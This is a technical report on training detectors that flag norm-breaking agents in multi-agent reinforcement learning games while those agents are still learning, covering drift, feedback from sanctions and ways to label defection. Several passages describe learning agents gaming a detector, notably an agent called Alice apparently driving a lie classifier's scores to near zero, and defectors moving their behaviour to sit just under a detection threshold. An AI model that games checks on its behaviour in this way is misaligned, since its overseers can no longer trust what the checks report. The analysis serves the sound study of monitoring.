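# Training detectors of defecting agents while all the agents keep learning

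## The problem, and why learning agents make it hard

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of software agents that learn in a shared environment, each trying actions and shifting its behaviour toward those that earn more reward. Where the agents draw on a common resource, or share a road or a market, the group usually does better if everyone follows some rule of behaviour (a norm). A single agent often does better still by breaking the norm while the others follow it. Such an agent is called a defector. A detector is a program that uses the agents' behaviour to classify which of them are defecting, so that the others can sanction them, for instance with a fine, a boycott or expulsion.

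In principle, a detector can be trained like any other classifier, by fitting a model to examples of agents that defect and agents that follow the rules. This is hard because the agents keep learning after the examples are collected, and part of what they learn is how to act when a detector is present.

### A harvesting game

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduces a game that this report uses as its example throughout. Agents walk around a grid and collect apples. Apples grow back faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby, and a patch picked bare stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. So each agent gains by picking fast, but all of them lose if everyone does. Agents can also fire a "time-out beam", which earns no reward in itself but removes any agent it hits for 25 steps.

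This is a Markov game. It has a set of states (where every agent and apple is), a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward function for each agent. An observation function gives each agent its own partial view of the state. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into a probability for each possible action. The value of a policy is the expected total reward over time, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of an agent's policy depends on the other agents' policies too.

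The conflict of interest also has a precise definition, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) give for two players in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They play cooperating and defecting policies against each other and record four average payoffs: R for each player when both cooperate, P for each when both defect, and, when only one defects, T for the defector and S for the cooperator. The game is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if either T > R (greed is rewarded) or P > S (defecting is safer than being the only cooperator). Cooperation in this sense is a property of a whole policy rather than a single action, and it comes in degrees. Leibo and colleagues therefore set two thresholds on a continuous measure, such as how often an agent fires its beam, and count a policy that falls between them as neither cooperating nor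 defecting.

The apple game has no written rule, so suppose the group has one against picking the last apples of a patch. An agent whose policy follows this rule is compliant, and an agent that strips patches for its own gain is a defector. Suppose also that no agent can watch every patch, but all can see how many apples each has collected.

### What the detector does

*A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019) defines a detector as a function with adjustable parameters that takes the sequence of an agent's actions, rewards or both so far and returns 1 for "defective" or 0 for "compliant". A detector can also return a probability, which its users turn into a label by applying a threshold.

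A detector wouldn't need to learn anything to enforce some norms, such as a quota on apples, where a counter would catch every breach. Breaches of the patch rule are harder to detect, because stripping shows up in the harvest only as a tendency to collect more apples, and a compliant agent in an area with many apples also collects a lot. The detector therefore has to learn from examples what a suspicious history looks like.

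Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on agents that had already finished training. Their conclusion lists several open problems, including the subject of this report, which is how to train effective detectors efficiently while the agents are still learning. Detection is easier when agents have finished training, because their behaviour stays similar from week to week and a sample of it remains representative. While agents are still learning, their behaviour may change enough that earlier samples no longer represent it.

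### Behaviour that changes by itself

This difficulty is called non-stationarity, meaning that the data a learner sees change over time. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the definition of a Markov game, in which transitions and rewards depend on every agent's actions. When the other agents change their policies, the environment changes from any one agent's point of view. In the paper's example of repeated rock-paper-scissors, one player comes to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first reacts to that, and neither ever settles. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) likewise notes that an agent's expected return can change even while its own policy and the rules of the game stay fixed.

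The apple game shows how large such changes can be. Perolat and colleagues ran it with independently learning agents and no detector or norm, and the group went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered and picked the apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and the agents learned not to use the beam because it gained them nothing. Then they became good at harvesting, and the stock collapsed in every episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned that removing a rival left more apples for themselves. They used the beam more, so fewer agents were picking at any one time, and the stock recovered.

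A detector fitted early in that history to flag large harvests would probably clear nearly all the agents by episode 1,200. They are far greedier by then, but each collects fewer apples because hardly any are left. A detector based on beam use would do no better, since beam use falls and then rises for reasons unrelated to the patch rule.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts the ways learning agents cope with each other's changes into five groups of increasing sophistication: ignore the change, forget old data, prepare for a fixed set of opponents, learn a model of the opponent, and reason about how the opponent reasons (theory of mind). These groups apply fairly well to detectors. A detector that is trained once and then deployed belongs to the first group, and one that is retrained on a sliding window of recent episodes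 belongs to the second. A sliding window leaves few examples to learn from when defectors are rare. If 2% of agents defect, a window of 500 agent histories holds about ten defectors. The more sophisticated options amount to training against a set of known defector policies, or predicting how defectors' behavior will change.

Other remedies do not carry over to detectors. Papoudakis and colleagues describe one, the centralised critic, which receives every agent's observations and actions during training, so that another agent's change of policy no longer appears as an unexplained change in the world. A detector already takes the agents' actions as input, but it lacks the current link between those actions and the label "defector", and observing more actions does not supply that link.

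The question that Sun and colleagues raised falls in a gap between two areas of research. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues leave out supervised learning on changing data where no other agents are active. Research on concept drift does study classifiers on changing data, but *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) points out that it often assumes the classifier's own predictions play no part in the change. A detector of defecting agents is a classifier, but the agents it classifies learn, and its output matters to them.

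### Four kinds of drift

Write *x* for the behaviour that the detector sees and *p* for the base rate, the share of agents that are in fact defecting. Let f_C(*x*) and f_D(*x*) be the probabilities with which compliant and defecting agents produce that behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an agent with history *x* is a defector:

P(defector | *x*) = p · f_D(*x*) / [p · f_D(*x*) + (1 − p) · f_C(*x*)]

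Training gives the detector an estimate of this quantity, and the estimate can go wrong in four ways.

- Compliant behaviour shifts, so f_C moves. Rule-keepers find better routes between patches, their harvests rise, and the detector starts to flag honest agents.
- Defecting behaviour shifts, so f_D moves. Defectors strip patches in some new way, or strip fewer of them, and the detector misses them.
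- The base rate shifts, so *p* moves. Others copy a successful defector, or sanctions drive defection down. Each group behaves as it did, but a flag now carries a different weight of evidence.
- The meaning of an act shifts. The same history *x* deserves a different label, because the norm has changed or the situation has. Stripping a patch at step 200 ruins it for the rest of the game. Stripping it at step 995 costs the group almost nothing, since everything resets five steps later.

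Gower-Winter and colleagues locate drift in much the same places: the frequencies of the classes, the features within each class, and the probability of a class given the features. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) call the shift in meaning target drift, a change in the mechanism that produces the label. They show that if the label has no effect on the features, target drift leaves the distribution of the features unchanged. Suppose the group tightens its rule from "leave one apple" to "leave three", and no agent has yet reacted. The harvests look the same as before, but the detector is now wrong about every agent that leaves two. Monitoring behaviour alone cannot detect this change, so fresh labels are needed.

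### The harvest example in numbers

Drift varies in how hard it is to repair. In a simple example, each agent's score is the number of apples it collects per 100 steps. Scores are normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 2 for compliant agents, a mean of 5 for defectors, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The detector flags every agent that scores above a threshold. The natural threshold is 3.5, halfway between the means, where the share of compliant agents flagged equals the share of defectors missed.

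| Situation | Compliant mean | Defector mean | Threshold | Compliant agents flagged | Defectors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training time | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Both means rise by 1, old threshold | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 30.9% | 99.4% |
| Both means rise by 1, new threshold | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| The means close in on each other | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 30.9% | 69.1% |

When all the agents get better at harvesting, both means rise by 1 and the old threshold flags nearly a third of the honest agents. But the groups are as far apart as before, so a detector that retrains on recent data will find the new threshold of 4.5 and return to its old error rates.

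When the average score of compliant agents rises to 3 and that of defectors drops to 4, the existing threshold already gives the best balance between false alarms and misses. The two groups' scores overlap, so moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Retraining on the same score cannot reduce the overlap, however many labels are used. The detector needs either another feature, such as the share of visited patches that an agent leaves bare, or more observations of the same one. Averaging over nine independent 100-step stretches cuts the standard deviation to a third, which restores the original rates of 6.7% and 93.3%. But this works only if the agents keep the same policies through all nine stretches, and agents that are still learning may not.

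A detector that helps reduce defection makes its own flags less trustworthy, even if no agent ever learns to evade it, because the base rate falls. With the original means and threshold, about 78% of flags are correct when 20% of the agents defect. If defection falls to 2%, the error rates stay the same but only about 22% of flags are correct, so most of the agents the detector exposes to sanctions are innocent. Raising the threshold to about 4.8 would minimize total errors at the 2% base rate, but the detector would then miss some 42% of the defectors.

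### When the flags cause the drift

Learning agents can change their behavior for many reasons, and sanctions add one that depends on the detector. When the detector flags an agent, the sanction lowers that agent's reward, and its learning algorithm moves the policy away from the behavior that preceded the sanction. The new policy then produces histories that the detector's training data do not contain. Retraining the detector on those histories changes what it flags, and the cycle repeats. Sanctions also affect compliant agents, since a harvester that is wrongly sanctioned learns to stay well below what the norm allows.

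In machine learning this is called performative prediction, where predicting something changes it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a two-step cycle in which the designer optimises a model and its use then shifts the data. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) distinguishes this from ordinary distribution shift, in which test data differ from training data, because here the learning algorithm itself alters the test data through the classifier it produces. Strategic classification is the special case in which subjects change their features on purpose. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) summarises the standard model, in which each subject chooses new features by weighing a better verdict against what it gives up to change them. A defector in the apple game would give up apples until the loss of one more outweighed the reduction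 in risk.

The obvious response is to retrain the detector whenever the data shift, and under suitable conditions this settles on a detector that is the best one for the data it gives rise to. But *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* also notes that this detector does not necessarily minimise the error when the population's response is taken into account.

The harvest example shows how bad the resting point can be. Suppose that defectors always learn to harvest right at the current threshold, on average, while compliant agents stay at 2. The first detector has its threshold at 3.5, so defectors drop from 5 to 3.5. Retraining puts the threshold halfway between 2 and 3.5, at 2.75. Defectors follow, and the next threshold is 2.375. False alarms rise from 6.7% to 22.7% to 35.4%, and the threshold eventually settles at 2, where the detector flags half of all agents and does no better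 than chance. If the threshold had stayed at 3.5, the detector would still miss half of the defectors, but it would flag only 6.7% of the compliant agents. Real defectors may not follow the threshold as closely as in this simplified example, but each retraining in it was the right choice given the data available at the time.

A low harvest score does not show whether the sanctions worked. If defectors harvest little because they have stopped stripping patches, the sanctions worked and only the fines still need to stop. If they still strip patches but have learned to keep their totals modest, the outcome is a failure because the detector has led them to hide their defection.

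Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call change of this origin endogenous non-stationarity. It occurs when using a policy changes the dynamics or rewards of a learning problem through the responses of other agents. Exogenous non-stationarity is change from outside causes, such as the seasons. (Barboza and colleagues use "endogenous drift" to mean a change in how one variable in a causal model affects another, whoever caused it.) Trivedi and colleagues wrote their definition for an AI system working among people, institutions and other algorithms, but it also fits a detector once its flags carry sanctions, if "flag, then sanction" counts as the policy.

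Trivedi and colleagues also argue that optimisation of this kind can undermine itself, because the harder a policy exploits a regularity in past behaviour, the more reason others have to break that regularity. For a detector, this would mean that defectors have most reason to change the feature that best identifies them and carries the heaviest sanction. The formal result assumes that others adapt in a way that harms whoever deployed the policy, and that they adapt strongly enough to outweigh its direct gain. The first assumption may fail for a detector, because defectors who adapt by complying spoil its training data but also give the group what it wanted.

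### Telling the two causes apart

The right response depends on why behaviour has changed. Retraining the detector is the remedy if harvests are rising because all the agents are becoming more skilled, but it may be causing the change if defectors are responding to the detection threshold by moving toward it. An observer who sees only that behaviour has changed cannot tell which is happening, and even noticing a change is hard while agents learn.

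In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two cooperating agents for 40,000 episodes, changed the reward function halfway, and ran a standard statistical test for change on the stream of rewards. With smoothed rewards, the test caught the change within about 100 episodes on average, but it had already raised about 300 false alarms before the change. With raw rewards, it raised no early alarms but missed the change in two of three runs. Their own method, which tests the recent variability of the smoothed rewards, cut the early alarms to about 11 but took about 250 episodes to detect the change. There were only three runs, and the delays varied widely between them, but the results show a trade-off between early alarms and late or missed detections, because ordinary learning looks a lot like the change the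 test is meant to catch.

A statistical link between the flags and the behaviour that follows can appear only because both change during training. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) tested for influence between pairs of agents from separate runs that had never met. It used transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one series helps to predict another beyond what that other's own past can do. The test found influence in 100% of the pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other, because each agent explored less and less as training went on, giving the two series a shared trend. Flag rates and harvests will usually both trend during training, so a naive test would likely find that the flags influence the harvests whether they do or not. A better comparison shuffles the data only within short blocks of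 training time, which keeps the trend in place. This reduced false positives to 5.25% and 5.50%, about what the test should allow, though the rate rose to 9.8% when four agents were learning in the same game.

An experiment can show more reliably whether a model is causing drift in its data. Gower-Winter and colleagues propose one for data streams, because ordinary drift alarms do not distinguish drift that a model causes from drift that would have occurred anyway. They temporarily replace the classifier's predictions with an arbitrary pattern across the range of a feature and switch the pattern at regular intervals. They then check whether cases become more or less common in the parts of that range where the imposed prediction was the one that matters to the subjects. If they do, the predictions are influencing the data. In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the method raised a false alarm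 in between 0% and 20% of the repetitions where predictions had no effect, and longer intervals made it more sensitive. In the apple game, this experiment would require flagging agents on a schedule regardless of guilt and sanctioning the innocent ones among them, which would be hard to justify in a live system.

A simulation offers an easier way to separate the drift in behaviour that sanctions cause from the drift that would have happened anyway. One can train the same group twice from the same starting point, once with sanctions and once with a detector whose flags lead to no sanctions, and compare how far behaviour drifts in each run. Because small random differences can send two training runs in different directions, the comparison needs many such pairs.

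## Defining defection and making labels before the agents start learning

Training a detector requires labelled examples, so the designer must first decide what the label "defector" means. *Defection*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science*, gives "cheating", "free riding" and "selfish" as synonyms, but each could be a different target for a detector. A detector could look for breaches of a stated rule, estimate how cooperative a policy is as a whole, or measure how much an agent's actions harm others.

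In the apple game, the same agent can count as a defector under one of these targets but not another. Stripping a patch just before the game resets, as in the earlier example, breaks the rule but harms almost nobody. An agent can also follow the rule by always leaving the last apple, but still leave its neighbours with very little by taking all the others before they arrive.

Some definitions of defection give an act the same label throughout training, while under others the label changes as the other agents learn.

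### Breaches of a stated rule

A stated rule gives the most consistent labels. A simulator knows the full state at every step, so a short program can check each move against the rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a framework by Neufeld that does this. Each state has descriptive tags, which in the apple game might include "one apple left in this patch". The tags determine which norms apply, and after each step the program returns the number of violations alongside the usual reward. The agent learns to predict its future violations the same way it learns to predict its future reward. A detector's designer could use the same count to label every agent's history with almost no extra work.

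The agents still need a detector because they can't observe the whole state, which the program can read. The detector has to infer the program's label from what the agents can observe.

Checking a rule is harder when the agents are language models acting in an open-ended world. In *Emergence World* (2026), a language model sorted 70,489 logged actions from five simulated worlds into violence, theft, arson, deception and resource hoarding. The paper uses only the deception flags. For violence, theft and arson, it counts distinct successful actions in the log, because the classifier also counted failed attempts, and even an agent's own note that it had stolen something, as separate violations. The classifier received the actions in batches of 50 and found no hoarding, which, according to the paper, does not show up reliably in batches of that size. Stripping patches would probably be hard to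 detect for the same reason, since it is also a pattern over many steps.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) gave its judge full transcripts and a written rubric for each environment. When it grouped 896 transcripts from one environment by behaviour, the good agents' transcripts often fell into a single cluster of compliant product marketing, while the bad agents broke the norms in many ways. If this pattern holds generally, a training set needs more variety among its defectors than among its compliant agents.

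*A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) uses the simulator's state to label violations of a rule against lying. Each agent has a small grid with food in it but can see only the other agents' grids, so the agents tell each other where the food is. Lying can benefit an agent because food that the victim fails to find may move to the liar's grid in a later round. But hunger garbles an agent's messages, so a liar that starves its partner can no longer rely on that partner's directions.

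Pittaras trained one agent, Alice, for 100,000 steps against a partner, Bob, that always told the truth. A message counted as betrayal if the square it pointed to most strongly held no food. This label was based on the message before hunger garbled it. Alice lied more as training went on, and earned more than an honest agent. Pittaras then ran the trained Alice for 500 episodes, which gave 4,982 examples with 33 features each, such as hunger, rewards and messages sent, and trained a small neural network to predict the label. The network reached a macro F1 of 68.35%, against 49.36% for a baseline that guessed by probability. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of betrayals flagged), and macro F1 averages it over the two classes. The result is modest, given that every example came from a single agent that had finished learning.

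The label also treats mistakes as lies. An untrained agent that sends random messages will often point to empty squares, so early in training it would often be labeled as lying. The classifier also stopped revealing lies when Pittaras used its probabilities as a penalty on Alice's reward. The betrayal scores fell to near zero, although the rule against lying had not changed. Pittaras thinks Alice was gaming the classifier and suspects that the features do not capture deception precisely enough.

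### Harm to the group depends on what the others do

A rule can forbid harmless acts and permit harmful ones, so a designer might prefer to define defection by its effects. *What counts as defection?*, a forum post, formalises the common idea that a defector gains at the group's expense. It starts from a strategy profile, which lists the strategy that each player follows, and gives each player *j* a weight α_j for how much that player's payoff counts. Player *i* defects against the profile by switching to action *a* if the switch meets two conditions:

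- Personal gain: P_i(*a*, s_−i) > P_i(s_i, s_−i)
- Social loss: Σ_j α_j P_j(*a*, s_−i) < Σ_j α_j P_j(s_i, s_−i)

Here P_j is player *j*'s payoff, s_i is what player *i* was doing before, and s_−i is what everyone else does. Because s_−i appears in both conditions, the same action can be a defection against some opponents but not others.

In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Suppose each gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 3. These payoffs also meet Leibo and colleagues' conditions for a social dilemma. The table shows what happens when a hunter switches from the stag to the hare, with both hunters' payoffs weighted equally.

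| Chance that the partner hunts the stag | Hunter's payoff, before and after | Group's payoff, before and after | Is the switch a defection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 → 2 | 4 → 4 | No, because the group loses nothing |
| 30% | 1.9 → 2.3 | 5.2 → 4 | Yes |
| 70% | 3.1 → 2.7 | 6.8 → 4 | No, because the hunter loses too |

The hunter makes the same switch in every row. With these payoffs, the switch is a defection whenever the partner's chance of hunting the stag is above 0% and below 50%. *What counts as defection?* proves that every stag hunt has such a range.

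In some prisoner's dilemmas, playing "defect" counts as a defection under the formal definition only if the other player also defects. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 (R), mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 8 (T) while the cooperator gets 0 (S). Playing "defect" against a cooperator raises the group's total from 6 to 8, so it doesn't count. Playing it against another defector lowers the total from 8 to 2 and raises the player's own payoff from 0 to 1. Leibo and colleagues exclude such games by requiring 2R > T + S.

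In the apple game, suppose two agents stand beside a patch with one apple left. Taking the apple ruins the patch if the other agent would have left it alone. But if the other agent is about to take it, the patch is lost anyway, and getting there first only moves one apple from one agent to the other. The group total stays the same, so this is not a defection if both agents' rewards are weighted equally. As all the agents become greedier during training, a growing share of last apples will be ones that another agent was about to take. A detector with labels based on group loss could then show defection falling while the agents continue to strip the patches.

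The definition also needs a reference profile. Nobody can defect against a Nash equilibrium (a profile in which no player gains by changing strategy alone), because the personal-gain condition always fails. If the agents settled into an equilibrium where everyone strips patches, and the designer used their current behaviour as the reference, no agent would count as a defector. The post suggests classifying departures from a desirable profile instead, such as one where nobody fires a beam, though it leaves the choice of profile as a free parameter.

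The weights are also a choice, and they determine whose losses count. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, study sellers that learn to keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts. Among the sellers, the undercutter is the defector, but customers benefit from the lower price. If the weighted sum includes customers, undercutting may not count as defection, and a detector that helps the sellers punish it would strengthen the cartel.

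Sivachandran and Paleja let the designer define defection with a "defection criterion" that takes a state and an action and returns 1 or 0. One of their three examples flags any departure from a known cooperative path. Another flags actions that cannot earn more than the competitive payoff, whatever the other agents do. The third flags periods in which an agent's lead in reward over the others is among the largest so far. In their own experiments, they use a simpler criterion that flags a price below the median of recent prices.

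Relative criteria like these last two adapt to drift in the agents' behaviour, because the standard moves with it. But the designer fixes the share of periods that the reward-lead criterion flags, so that share can't show whether defection is becoming more or less common. Similarly, a criterion based on the group's median flags nobody when all the agents strip patches at the same steady rate.

Errors in the criterion also weaken anything the designer builds on it. To detect punishment, Sivachandran and Paleja measure how differently one seller acts after the other defects than after it cooperates, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if the true difference is at least ε, and at most a share α of each kind of label is wrong, the measured difference is at least ε − 2α. With 10% of each kind of label wrong, a true difference of 0.2 could be measured as 0.

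### Building policies of known cooperativeness

A designer can label whole policies instead of judging individual acts. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) built their own policies, so they knew how cooperative each one was before training a detector on it.

Wang and colleagues first trained a cooperative and a defecting baseline policy for each agent by changing its reward. In the basic version, agent *i* trains on r_i + att_ij · r_j, where r_i and r_j are the two agents' rewards and att_ij, between 0 and 1, is the weight *i* gives to *j*'s reward. At 0 the agent learns to be selfish, and at 1 it learns to maximise the total reward. They used two games, Fruit Gathering and Apple-Pear. In Fruit Gathering, which Leibo and colleagues introduced, two agents collect apples and can fire beams that temporarily remove each other. In Apple-Pear,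 one agent prefers apples and the other pears, and a defecting agent takes both. For Apple-Pear they trained the two agents as a single learner on a weighted sum of both rewards, which avoids non-stationarity during baseline training.

Training a separate policy for every degree of cooperation would take too long, so they mixed the two baselines:

π^w = w · π^c + (1 − w) · π^d

Here π^c is the cooperative policy, π^d the defecting one, and w the cooperation degree, from 0 to 1. If the cooperative policy fires its beam with probability 0.1 in some state and the defecting policy with probability 0.7, then a policy with degree 0.3 fires with probability 0.52. The degrees only rank policies, so one with degree 0.6 is more cooperative than one with 0.3, but not twice as cooperative. When Wang and colleagues played the mixtures against each other, an agent with a lower degree earned more reward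 against a fixed partner, and the two agents' total reward rose when both degrees rose, as a prisoner's dilemma requires.

The detector is a recurrent neural network that reads a sequence of game states and outputs the probability that the other agent is using its cooperative baseline. It trains only on the two extremes, the cooperative baseline (labelled 1) and the defecting baseline (labelled 0). An extra part of the network learns to reconstruct the input images, which helps the shared layers find useful features. For Fruit Gathering, the training set had 4,000 sequences for each of four lengths between 40 and 70 states, half from each baseline. For Apple-Pear, it had 10,000 sequences for each length from three to eight states.

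Wang and colleagues then tested the network on policies with degrees from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its output rose almost linearly with the true degree in both games, although it had never trained on the degrees in between. They show this in plots and give no accuracy figure. The line depends on the observing agent's own policy, so they fit a separate line for each of the observer's policies. During play, the observer uses the line for the policy closest to its current one.

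This result is limited because an intermediate policy chooses each action from a blend of the two baselines, so its history contains behaviour the detector has already seen, in different proportions. A defector that learns a new way to exploit others is not a blend of the baselines. In Fruit Gathering, detection depends mainly on how often an agent fires its beam, so an agent that never fires but takes all the fruit from every patch could be classified as fully cooperative.

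Once play begins, the observer smooths its estimate of the other agent's degree. Each new estimate is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times the network's latest output. The observer then plays a mixture slightly more cooperative than that estimate, so it offers cooperation without risking much. When two such agents played each other, they reached full cooperation even when both started by defecting.

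The tests closest to the problem of learning agents used an opponent that switched between its two baselines without warning, every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 100 to 500 steps in Fruit Gathering. The observer earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair's total was higher than if the observer had always defected. But detection became less accurate when the opponent switched quickly, because the opponent might have switched again by the time the observer noticed a change and adapted.

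In Fruit Gathering, α is 0.02, so the estimate takes about 34 steps to cover half the distance to a new value and about 114 to cover 90% of it. The actual delay is longer, because the network reads the last 50 states, and just after a switch most of them still come from the old policy. If an opponent switched every 100 steps, the estimate would never settle. A larger α would shorten the delay but let more of the network's errors into the estimate.

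These opponents also only returned to behaviour the detector knew. A learning agent can move to behaviour that neither baseline covers, and waiting longer does not help with that. Detection is also harder with more players. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends tit-for-tat to larger groups, and its agent struggled to protect itself and to encourage cooperation when it had to detect who was cooperating instead of being told.

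### Learning which actions hurt the observer

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, do without labelled policies. Their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, gives each agent *i* a network that learns which actions of another agent *j* would hurt *i* most. The network takes in what agent *i* observes and what everyone except *j* is doing, and outputs a probability for each of *j*'s possible actions. Training maximises

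J = E[−r_i(s, **a**) + β · H(σ)]

where σ is the network's output, the action of *j* in the joint action **a** is drawn from σ, r_i is agent *i*'s reward on that same step, and H is entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more even. In effect, the network chooses actions for *j* as if its aim were to leave *i* with as little as possible. The entropy term, with weight β, stops it from putting all the probability on the single worst action, so that less harmful actions also get a meaningful score.

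An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of actions available to *j*, which is the probability it would have if all actions were equally likely. Once the network has converged, Tang and colleagues freeze it and start training the agents' policies, so the definition of defection stays fixed while the agents' behaviour changes.

The same probabilities determine the size of the punishment. An action whose probability is above the uniform level gets a weight w equal to that probability divided by the probability of the most harmful action. Any other action gets a weight of 0. The punished agent loses w · δ and the punisher loses w · c, where δ and c are their losses under a full punishment. Tang and colleagues tested these weights in a public goods game, where players contribute to a pot that grows and is then divided equally among them. The weights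 were 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 for contributing 0.1, 0.70 for contributing 0.2, and 0 for a full contribution. If a full contribution is 1, as in their standard version of the game, contributing 0.1 or 0.2 does 90% or 80% of the harm of contributing nothing, so the weights are roughly proportional to the harm.

A separate rule sets the probability of punishing a defection at all, to avoid wasting punishment on agents that don't respond to it. The rule divides play into windows of equal length and measures how often *j* defects in each. A window counts as ineffective if *j*'s defection rate is still above a small tolerance and has either not fallen since the previous window or stayed close to its earlier average. The probability of punishing is 1 minus the share of past windows that were ineffective, so it is 0.6 if four of ten were ineffective.

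The rule automatically counts punishment as effective in the earliest windows, so an agent that defects at a constant rate would face a punishment probability of 0.1 after ten windows. This saves the punisher money, but it also lets an agent that keeps defecting for long enough escape most of its fines. In the experiments, learning opponents moved toward cooperation instead of holding out. Another weakness is that the rule relies on the frozen network to count defections. If *j* finds a harmful action that the network doesn't recognise, the count falls and the rule treats the punishment as a success.

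To test how much each part contributes, Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a randomly initialised one, and separately fixed the punishment probability at 1. The table gives the total reward the agents collected from each game.

| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.628 | 119.618 | 18.96 | 439.283 |
| Random network in place of the trained one | 0.010 | 31.804 | 0.014 | 60.645 |
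| Punishment probability always 1 | 24.617 | 119.458 | 18.959 | 438.760 |

In the Coin Game, an agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin was the partner's colour. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) calculates that two agents that pick up coins regardless of colour average 0 points each. The score of 0.01 with a random network is therefore consistent with mutual defection, though agents that collected nothing would score about the same.

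The trained network clearly matters, but a random network is a weak comparison. The written rule "don't take the other agent's coins" would identify every defection in the Coin Game, and the ablation does not show whether the learned network does better than this rule. The table also can't show the value of the adaptive probability, because it leaves out the cost of punishing, which the adaptive probability is meant to reduce.

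Tang and colleagues also argue mathematically that their agents converge to cooperation in the public goods game. With five players, contributing 1 returns only 0.6 to the contributor, so a player saves 0.4 by contributing nothing. If each of the four others fines a defector δ, the fines outweigh that saving when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In simulation, cooperation was complete at every tested punishment cost only when δ was at least 0.3. The argument assumes that all the other players fine every defector and that nobody fines a cooperator. With a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, the condition becomes δ > 0.1 / (1 − m − f). If both rates are 30.9%, as they were in the harvest example when the two groups' scores moved closer together, the minimum fine rises to about 0.26.

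### What the frozen network can miss

Harm to one observer is different from a breach of a norm. In the apple game, a compliant agent that takes an apple the observer was about to pick reduces the observer's reward on that step, while a defector that strips a patch on the far side of the map doesn't reduce it until later. A network trained on same-step reward would therefore flag the compliant agent and miss the defector.

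The uniform threshold causes a related problem because it compares each action with the alternatives and not with a norm. Suppose *j* has four actions. Three give the observer a reward of 1, and the fourth is a gift that raises this to 1.2. For a single situation, the objective is highest when each action's probability is proportional to exp(−r_i/β). With β at 0.2, the three ordinary actions get about 0.30 each and the gift about 0.11. The uniform level is 0.25, so all three ordinary actions count as defections, and since they tie for the most harmful, each receives the full fine. In the games where Tang and colleagues tested the method against an agent that always cooperates, it mostly left that agent alone. But those games have a clear cooperative choice, which many situations in the apple game lack.

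Delayed harm is harder to deal with. Even a direct attack, such as hitting the observer with the time-out beam, does most of its damage over the following 25 steps. In the Foraging game, taking a forbidden berry permanently lowers the value of ordinary berries, so much of the harm also comes later, but the method still worked. Tang and colleagues show the network's graded judgements only for the public goods game and the stag hunt, so it is unclear how the network recognised agents that took forbidden berries.

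An earlier method does account for later harm. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) trains a "niceness network" to estimate how one agent's actions help or harm another. In a coin game, the network gave negative scores to taking the other agent's coins and to moving toward those coins. Moving toward a coin doesn't reduce the other agent's reward on that step, so a measure based on same-step reward would miss the harm.

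The obvious solution is to replace the observer's reward on the same step with its expected total reward from then on, but this removes much of the justification for freezing the network. The rules of the game determine the reward for a given state and set of actions, so that part of the definition doesn't change as the agents learn. Expected future reward also depends on what all the agents will do next. For example, leaving one apple in a patch so that it can regrow is worthless if a neighbour is about to take that apple. A network trained to estimate long-term harm would therefore become out of date as the agents' policies changed, and would need retraining alongside them.

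Freezing the same-step version still assumes that the network has seen situations like those that come up later. A network trained on the early episodes of the runs by Perolat and colleagues, when apples were plentiful, would have seen few nearly bare patches with several agents competing for the last apple. Most of the later defections would happen in such patches, so the network would have to extrapolate to classify them. The agents also see only part of the map, so the same view may come to mean something different as other agents change their behavior out of sight.

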